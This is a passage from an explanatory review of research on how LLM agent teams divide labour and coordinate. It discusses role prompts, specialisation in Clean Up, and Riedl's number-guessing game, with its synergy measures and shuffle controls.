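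*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) tests how much the division of labour depends on the prompt by deleting the role descriptions from teams that solve maths problems. The share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer rose from at most 12% to at least 85% in all three models. Most of the change came from the Planner, which had seldom given answers in its role. The new prompt also asked every agent for its current best answer, which may have caused part of the change. The roles did not improve the team's first answer.

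Roles can also appear without labels. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, seven agents played Clean Up. Three collected 57 to 60 apples each, three collected none and stayed at the river, and one hardly moved. The paper calls this genuine specialisation, but each agent had its own separately trained component, so training may have fixed the roles. A run with seven copies of one cleaner would help to show whether it did. Claude Opus 5.5's role in the mixed team at the river, described at the start, is a better candidate for a responsive one, because it did more of the cleaning as other models did less.

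Two other studies found opposite patterns. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents settled into a stable division of labour, with a "lock-in" score of 0.972. The agents had equal skills, so differences in skill cannot explain who took which job. But a stable division does not show whether another agent would take over if one left. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents reorganised themselves for each task, and groups of eight used 5,006 different role names. This count is weak evidence of flexible behaviour, because different names may describe the same work. The stronger evidence is that some agents chose to stay out of a task when they judged that they had too little to add.

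*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) controls for chance more carefully. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know how many players there are.

Suppose the target is 123. If all ten agents guess 12, the sum is 120, and if they all guess 13, it is 130. Agents that all follow the same strategy will jump back and forth between these two guesses forever. To succeed, they have to behave differently from one another, for example with seven guessing 12 and three guessing 13.

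Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the game instructions, the second added an invented personality for each agent, and the third also told agents to think about what others might do. Riedl then tested for synergy, which is information that agents provide only in combination. If two people each toss a coin, for example, knowing whether the coins match requires both results.

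Riedl shuffled the records to test whether such patterns could arise by chance. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removes any lasting roles, while shuffling in time disrupts how the agents adjust to one another. Another control used simple programs that all search for the number in the same way without coordinating.

Agents differed from one another more when they had personalities, and most when the prompt also told them to think about others. But the three prompts led to similar success rates. The evidence for synergy depends on the control used. In one analysis, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy beyond that of the simple programs. When Riedl instead removed steady trends over time, only the other two sets of groups passed. On another test, 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce, although Riedl reports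 a highly significant result for all groups combined.

The third prompt also partly assigns any complementary roles that agents take on, because it tells them to consider whether others might be guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". The agents saw only the group's result, so they could not infer what any particular partner intended.

Tests with other models show that agents can differ without dividing the work usefully. With only the game instructions, agents differed significantly in 86% of the groups made up of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but these groups found the number only 11% of the time. Agents differed in fewer of the Gemini 2.0 Flash groups, 64%, but these groups succeeded 60% of the time. Agents using the reasoning model Qwen3 often recognised that the others' guesses might be changing, but got stuck in repetitive reasoning when they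 tried to allow for this. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.
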